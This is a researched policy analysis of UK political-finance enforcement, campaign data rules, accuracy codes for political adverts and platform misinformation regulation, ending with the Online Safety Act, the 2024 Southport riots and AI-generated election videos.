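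Labour ministers accepted the case for larger fines in the 2025 strategy, noting that parties had received almost £98 million in donations in 2024. They chose a maximum of £500,000 and left out the 4 per cent. They also promised safeguards for poorer parties, especially in Northern Ireland, where some significant parties have very low incomes and a large fine could upset the political balance. Other measures would stop parties from abusing the system, presumably by making themselves look poorer than they were. The UK Government's *Electoral Commission* (2026), a policy paper on the Bill, confirms that the limit would apply to each offence. Ministers intend to set it through secondary legislation.

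This plan protects small parties better than the committee's formula did, but it is more lenient towards the biggest spenders. A £500,000 fine would have been about 1.7 per cent of Labour's campaign spending in 2024. The new maximum may also make little difference to routine cases. Jeffrey calls the Commission's penalties "laughable" and cites Reform UK, which was fined £2,187.50 over missing imprints when it had just received £72 million. But that fine was well below both existing maximums, so the limit did not keep it low. Ministers expect the Commission to revise its enforcement policy to explain how it will use the new maximum.

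### What the Commission still wants

Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, told MPs in November 2026 that the Bill would "close off very long held weaknesses", but that several of its political finance provisions needed strengthening. Kambo (2026) reports in *Loose ends* that Rangarajan was also worried about the "tight" time available to train parties, candidates and volunteers in the new rules. The government had just tabled another 180 amendments, bringing its total to almost 300, and one ran to five pages. Sam Hartley, the Commission's director of policy, said that campaigners needed some reassurance that ministers would eventually consolidate electoral law.

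The Commission will need enough staff to use its new powers. Edwards told Puttnam's committee that resources were not the problem, but the Commission was not then responsible for thousands of candidates. Spotlight on Corruption calculates that the Commission spends a third as much per voter as its Irish counterpart, and will still be well behind several comparable countries after planned increases up to 2029. In Hansard's *Foreign Interference in UK Politics*, one peer asked what extra money the Commission would get, and complained that the government was imposing rules on parties when it should have sought their agreement.

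Campaigners also want to protect the Commission from political pressure. The 2022 Act let ministers draw up a statement of priorities, subject to Parliament's approval, that the Commission must take into account. In July 2025 the Labour government planned to issue a new statement, but it has since decided to give up the power. Jeffrey welcomes this and also wants ministers to accept an amendment from Lord Evans of Weardale that would stop any one party from dominating the Speaker's Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the Commission and examines its budget.

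### The code on personal data

The committee's final proposal on elections dealt with the personal data that campaigners use to decide whom to target. Pascal Crowe of the Open Rights Group told members that parties built profiles of voters by combining the electoral roll with commercial data, such as credit histories from Experian. Data protection law gives extra protection to political opinions, and the ICO also treats inferences about someone's opinions as personal data. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets parties process some of this information without consent, partly to support "democratic engagement", but only where it is necessary and proportionate. The ICO said that in most circumstances campaigners needed a person's explicit consent before using such data for political messages.

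The parties' written answers suggested that they did not all read the law this way. The Conservatives and Labour cited the exemptions without explaining how they thought these were limited. Labour said it bought no information from outside companies, which contradicted the Open Rights Group's evidence. The committee asked whether the party had used data brokers in the 2019 election and got no reply. Puttnam may have been referring partly to this when he told ministers that some of the written evidence was untrue. The Liberal Democrats said they used sensitive data only with explicit consent, but the committee cited a Sky News report that they had profiled voters without it.

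The ICO had called for a statutory code in 2018 and published a draft in August 2019, including advice on buying data from brokers. The committee asked the government to give the code statutory force. Courts and regulators generally have to take account of a statutory code, so a party would find it harder to dismiss the ICO's reading of the law as opinion.

Smith told peers that she had "a few concerns" about the draft (House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee, *Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies*). She did not want it to stop MPs and councillors from reporting back to constituents or surveying their views, and she wanted to preserve existing uses of the electoral register. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, agreed and said the Conservative Party had raised similar concerns in its response to the ICO. The committee called Smith's answer unconstructive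 and told the government to settle its concerns with the ICO.

The ICO published its final guidance, which had no statutory force, in March 2021. In the 2025 strategy's enforcement proposals, ministers mentioned data protection only as a subject on which the Electoral Commission could share information with other regulators.

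## False claims in political adverts, on platforms and during COVID-19

A campaigner can obey every rule on imprints, spending and personal data and still make false claims to voters. Lord Puttnam's committee wanted one code for political adverts and another for what people post on platforms. It used "misinformation" for false or misleading information when it could not tell whether anyone meant to deceive, and "disinformation" for clear cases of deceit. Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve, a philosopher and crossbench peer, gave the example of someone who says the moon is blue cheese, which is misinformation if the speaker believes it and disinformation if the speaker knows it is false. The committee wanted the law to cover both, because a false cure can injure people whatever its author believed.

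### The evidence of harm

Much of the evidence about elections came from Full Fact's research during the 2019 campaign. According to the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee, 17 per cent of the public said that false and misleading claims had made them less likely to vote. People in focus groups said such claims had made them lose trust in politics, and some were angry. These self-reports do not show how many stayed at home on polling day, and someone who already disliked politicians might well blame false claims for a decision made for other reasons.

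The internet was only partly responsible for the claims that reached voters. The Conservatives put the "cost of Corbyn" at £2,400 a year for every worker, while Labour claimed its policies would leave people £6,716 better off. The committee called both figures "largely meaningless". Sympathetic newspapers reported them with little criticism, and the parties then repeated them in online adverts.

The pandemic made the subject more urgent. In April 2020 Ofcom found that the false claim people saw most often online linked the virus to 5G mobile networks. People attacked telecoms workers and equipment. The boxer Amir Khan and the actor Woody Harrelson posted about the theory to more than three million Instagram followers between them. Television also helped spread such claims. London Live, a local channel, let the conspiracy theorist David Icke talk about the pandemic for 80 minutes almost unchallenged,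 and a presenter on ITV's *This Morning* suggested that people were right to worry about 5G.

The committee also cited two studies from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In one, researchers examined false COVID-19 claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Politicians, celebrities and other public figures made only 20 per cent of the claims but drew 69 per cent of the engagement, meaning likes, shares and comments. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already prominent, so the sample may exaggerate public figures' share. Even so, the finding suggests that a platform could do a lot about misinformation by monitoring its largest accounts.

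In the other study, 38 per cent of social media users reported seeing a lot of false or misleading information about the virus, but the researchers found no link between getting news from social media and knowing less about the virus. The committee accepted that online misinformation was not clearly worse than offline misinformation. The study's finding does not rule out serious harm, because a survey of average knowledge could easily miss the few people who set fire to a phone mast. But it fits poorly with Puttnam's prediction in the foreword that unchecked misinformation would result in the collapse of public trust.

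Chloe Smith, the elections minister, told the committee there was no need to think Britain was vulnerable to interference. Members called this "worryingly complacent". They could imagine a campaign of false claims keeping people from the polls, or persuading them afterwards that the result was illegitimate. A later UK Parliament committee paper quotes Rory Cormac, an academic who studies covert action, as saying that foreign interference is a bigger threat to trust in an election than to its outcome.

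### An accuracy code for political adverts

Commercial adverts in Britain must be legal, decent, honest and truthful. The advertising industry writes its own codes and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces them, referring persistent offenders to Trading Standards. Until 1999 some of the rules, such as those on offensiveness, also applied to political adverts. The industry then exempted political adverts altogether, because of doubts about whether the ASA could rule quickly enough, concerns about the Human Rights Act 1998, and disagreement among the main parties. An energy company would therefore need evidence to advertise savings of £6,716, but a political party would not.

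Electoral law contains one narrow rule about truth. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds for believing it. The rule does not cover false figures about a party's tax plans. An election court used it to overturn the Labour MP Phil Woolas's victory in 2010, six months after polling day.

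The committee wanted the ASA, the Electoral Commission, Ofcom and the UK Statistics Authority to form a joint committee on political advertising. The four regulators would work with the parties on a code, with sanctions, against "fundamentally inaccurate advertising" during parliamentary and mayoral elections and referendums, and would rule on alleged breaches. Helen Margetts of the University of Oxford had told peers that every regulator she had asked wanted somebody else to do the job. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, suggested sharing it so that no single regulator's reputation would be at risk. He had in mind a temporary body for each campaign. The committee preferred a permanent one, partly because important political activity continues between elections, although its proposed code would not apply then.

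Parker said "fundamentally" mattered because most disputed claims in political adverts are not outright lies and have arguments on both sides. He thought any ruling on them would probably end in judicial review, where a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully, and he expected judges to give political speakers a lot of latitude. He thought a code limited to outright lies could work.

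Banning only outright lies would make the code easier to defend in court, but it would also catch much less. The "cost of Corbyn" estimate rested on assumptions that Full Fact considered flawed, and a party lawyer could argue at length about whether a flawed estimate is fundamentally inaccurate. Lord Bassam of Brighton, a Labour peer, later cited an analysis in which 88 per cent of the Conservatives' Facebook adverts in 2019 used statistics that Full Fact had disputed (Hansard). Many of those adverts might have survived such a ban. The Coalition for Reform in Political Advertising, a campaign group, wanted a stricter test under which any objective, quantifiable claim had to be accurate, and reported that 84 per cent of the public supported a legal requirement of this kind.

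Matthew d'Ancona, a journalist at Tortoise Media, warned against creating a "Ministry of Truth". The Conservatives thought a free press should scrutinise claims. Labour replied that political adverts already faced more restrictions than commercial ones, but the restrictions it cited concerned disclosure rather than accuracy. The committee called these concerns legitimate but said the exemption damaged confidence in public debate. Its narrow test and choice of independent regulators offered some protection against censorship, though d'Ancona objected to officials judging political truth at all.

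Ruling quickly enough was a harder problem. Lord Currie, the ASA's chairman, said a regulator would need substantial resources to keep up with a campaign, and the committee proposed a fast-track procedure. But if the regulators wrongly condemned an advert two days before a vote, no appeal could undo the effect. The losing side in a dispute would also have a strong incentive to attack the regulator, so Currie feared that regulating political adverts could weaken trust in the ASA's other rulings.

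Currie doubted that the ASA's model could work without the parties' support, since the ASA depends on advertisers' consent. Parker argued that the system would have political support by definition, because Parliament would have to pass the law creating it. This is only partly true, because a government with a majority can impose a code that its opponents regard as rigged. The committee told the parties they had a duty to engage, citing the Nolan Principles, which set standards of honesty and openness for people in public life.

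Lord Parkinson rejected the idea on the government's behalf in 2022. He told the Lords that it was "not for state quangos" to regulate what parties and candidates said, and that voters should judge the accuracy of campaign material themselves. Ministers have preferred to show voters the source of a claim. According to the UK government's *Transparency in digital*, they described digital imprints in 2019 as essential for "tackling disinformation online".

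### The proposed Ofcom code for platforms

The committee's plans for unpaid posts depended on the duty of care that the government had proposed in its Online Harms white paper of April 2019. Platforms would be legally required to protect users from harm, and Ofcom would explain how in codes of practice. Ministers wanted to concentrate on harm to individuals, but the committee wanted the duty to cover harm to democracy too, and asked for a bill that expressly included misinformation and disinformation.

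If someone uploaded a video to YouTube claiming that 5G spreads the virus, an accredited fact-checker would examine it under the committee's code and publish a verdict with sources. Ofcom and the platforms would agree on how to accredit fact-checkers, starting from the standards of the International Fact-Checking Network, whose members must also correct their mistakes openly. The verdict would go into an open database. YouTube, Facebook and every other platform would then have to flag the video as misinformation and stop recommending it to new audiences. Ofcom would work with the platforms to test how best to word the warning and whether to show the fact-check to people who had already engaged with the video.

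The video would stay online, and people could still search for it or send it to a friend. Jennifer Cobbe of the University of Cambridge told the committee that a conspiracy video with ten viewers became a public policy issue only when a platform's algorithms showed it to a large audience. Cristian Vaccari of Loughborough University drew the same distinction between free speech and free reach.

The committee also wanted platforms to be responsible for harmful posts they recommended if the posts had spread beyond a certain point or came from users with large audiences. It did not set the thresholds. Ofcom would be able to fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover and make internet providers block platforms that repeatedly broke the rules.

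### Did fact-checking work?

The model was Facebook's existing programme, which sent fact-checkers a queue of suspicious posts, paid them for each article they wrote, and gave less prominence to posts they had marked false or misleading. In April 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content, based on about 7,500 articles. Karim Palant, a policy manager at the company, told the committee that this cut a post's spread by 80 per cent.

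Nobody outside Facebook could check that figure. Independent researchers had no access to the queue, and even the fact-checkers did not know whether a person or an algorithm had selected a post. An 80 per cent cut also does not help the people who saw the post before anyone checked it.

The campaign group Avaaz wanted platforms to send corrections to people who had already seen false claims. It built an imitation of Facebook to test the idea and found that corrections reduced belief in false claims by 50 per cent. The result was encouraging, but Avaaz was testing its own policy, and the effect might differ on Facebook itself. Facebook had tried corrections during the 2019 election but was unsure of their effect.

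Later research supports the general approach but suggests a smaller effect. Cameron Martel and David Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) combined 21 experiments involving about 14,000 participants. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent on average and willingness to share them by 24.7 per cent. Among people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 per cent, which is good evidence against the worry that corrections backfire on sceptics.

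Fact-checkers could check only a fraction of the false material online. Full Fact had seven fact-checkers and Channel 4 had three. Facebook's only UK partners were Full Fact, FactCheckNI in Northern Ireland and, from March 2020, Reuters. Its fact-checking programme in the Netherlands had effectively ended when its only partner there left. The committee admitted that fact-checking was not enough for a problem of this scale, and asked Ofcom to help find funding that would keep fact-checkers independent of both government and platforms. Full Fact (2020), which stood to gain from such funding, welcomed the committee's report. The committee disclosed that its policy analyst had worked at Full Fact on secondment during the 2019 election.

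Automation could also spread mistakes. In late 2019, Google told people who asked whether Muslims paid council tax that they did not. Its software had taken the false claim from a Full Fact page and presented it as Full Fact's verdict. Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president, told the committee that machine learning systems could be "brittle". If every platform had to act on the same database, a similar error could appear on all of them at once.

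The Dutch partner had left because Facebook exempted politicians from fact-checking. Palant said the company did not want to referee political disputes. But the exemption covered some of the people most able to spread a false claim, and Allan Leonard of FactCheckNI said it gave the public the impression that fact-checkers ignored politicians. The committee's code had neither this exemption nor the "fundamentally inaccurate" test, so a fact-checker could have limited the reach of a party leader's misleading post even if the same words would have been acceptable in a paid advert.

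Baroness Fox of Buckley, an unaffiliated peer, attacked this reliance on fact-checkers in the 2022 debate, citing the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Platforms and much of the scientific establishment had treated the theory as dangerous misinformation before accepting it as plausible. Under the committee's code, platforms would have stopped recommending posts about it during the months when people most wanted to discuss it, and a corrections policy would have helped only afterwards.

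Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, mentioned a remedy that doesn't require judging what is true. He said the joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill had heard that making Facebook posts slightly harder to share would reduce misinformation as much as the company's whole fact-checking programme did.

### What the Online Safety Act covers

At first the government seemed willing to accept much of the plan. The *Online Harms White Paper* (2020), its full response to the consultation, gave lies about vaccines as an example of what the law would address. The duty would still concern harm to individuals, and only the largest, riskiest services would have to act on material that was legal but harmful to adults. In March 2022, Parkinson confirmed that the bill covered misinformation.

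In November 2022 ministers removed the Online Safety Bill's duties on legal material seen by adults, after objections that platforms would censor lawful speech. This removed most of what the bill would have done about misinformation, which is usually legal. The bill became law as the Online Safety Act in October 2023. In 2020 Puttnam's committee had warned that the legislation might take until late 2023 or 2024, which it called unacceptable.

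The Act deals with some deliberate falsehoods. Foreign interference is a priority offence, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Disinformation* (2024), so platforms must work to prevent it. The Act also made it an offence to send a knowingly false message intended to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm. Ofcom had to set up an advisory committee on misinformation, but the committee cannot order a platform to label anything. The maximum fine, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, is higher than Puttnam's committee requested.

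| What someone posts | Under the committee's code | Under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| A sincere but false claim that 5G spreads a virus | After a fact-check, all platforms flag it and stop recommending it | Usually legal, so each platform follows its own rules |
| A fake cure, from someone who knows it is false and means to injure people | The same | A crime, and platforms must remove it once they know of it |
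| Posts by a foreign state's agents posing as British voters | The same, if a fact-checker finds them false | Platforms must reduce the risk in advance if the posts amount to foreign interference |
| A party's misleading figure about a rival's tax plans | The same | Legal, with some protection as content of democratic importance |

For most other false claims, the government relied on persuasion. According to PoliticsHome's *Government reconvening social media firms tackle misinformation*, Saqib Bhatti, then the technology minister, said before the 2024 election that ministers could do "everything we can" to protect democracy only if the biggest platforms cooperated. A government unit, called the Counter Disinformation Unit until 2023 and then the National Security and Online Information Team, also watched for false information. UK Parliament's *X Corp* (2024) describes its revised remit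 as the gravest national security risks, including threats from foreign states and threats to elections.

In January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users, which appear when people who normally disagree find them helpful. The announcement did not end Meta's fact-checking programme in Britain, but that programme depends on the company's goodwill, because nothing in the Online Safety Act requires Meta to employ fact-checkers or act on their verdicts.

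### After the riots of 2024

False claims about the identity of the man who murdered three girls in Southport helped to set off riots in July and August 2024. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the spread of those claims even if it had been fully in force. The committee wanted platforms to make fact-checked falsehoods less prominent where they could cause serious harm. This was similar to the Puttnam committee's code, which had no such threshold of harm.

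The MPs also blamed the platforms' business models. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) summarises their argument that companies profit from engaging content whether or not it is false, and that neither the companies nor advertisers were dealing with this. The government agreed with many of the conclusions but rejected several recommendations, including a call for online safety legislation covering generative AI platforms. The MPs renewed their demands in 2026.

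In 2022 Fox raised an objection that could also be made to the MPs' plan for fact-checked falsehoods. She told the Lords that "misinformation" had become a "politically loaded" term, used to silence people who challenged official views (Hansard). A threshold of serious harm reduces that danger, but somebody still has to decide which claims are false before all the facts are known. The police could quickly establish that the name circulating online in the Southport case was wrong, but Fox's laboratory example took much longer to reassess.

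In May 2026 MPs questioned Full Fact, the think tank Demos and the Center for Countering Digital Hate for an inquiry into modernising elections, according to the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Modernising Elections* (2026). None of the three changes to imprints planned in the Representation of the People Bill concerns accuracy. As the law stands, a party that paid to promote an AI-generated video of a rival candidate taking a bribe would have to put its name on the video, and might also commit the section 106 offence. If the video showed the rival promising to double income tax, the party would still have to put its name on it but might not commit the offence.
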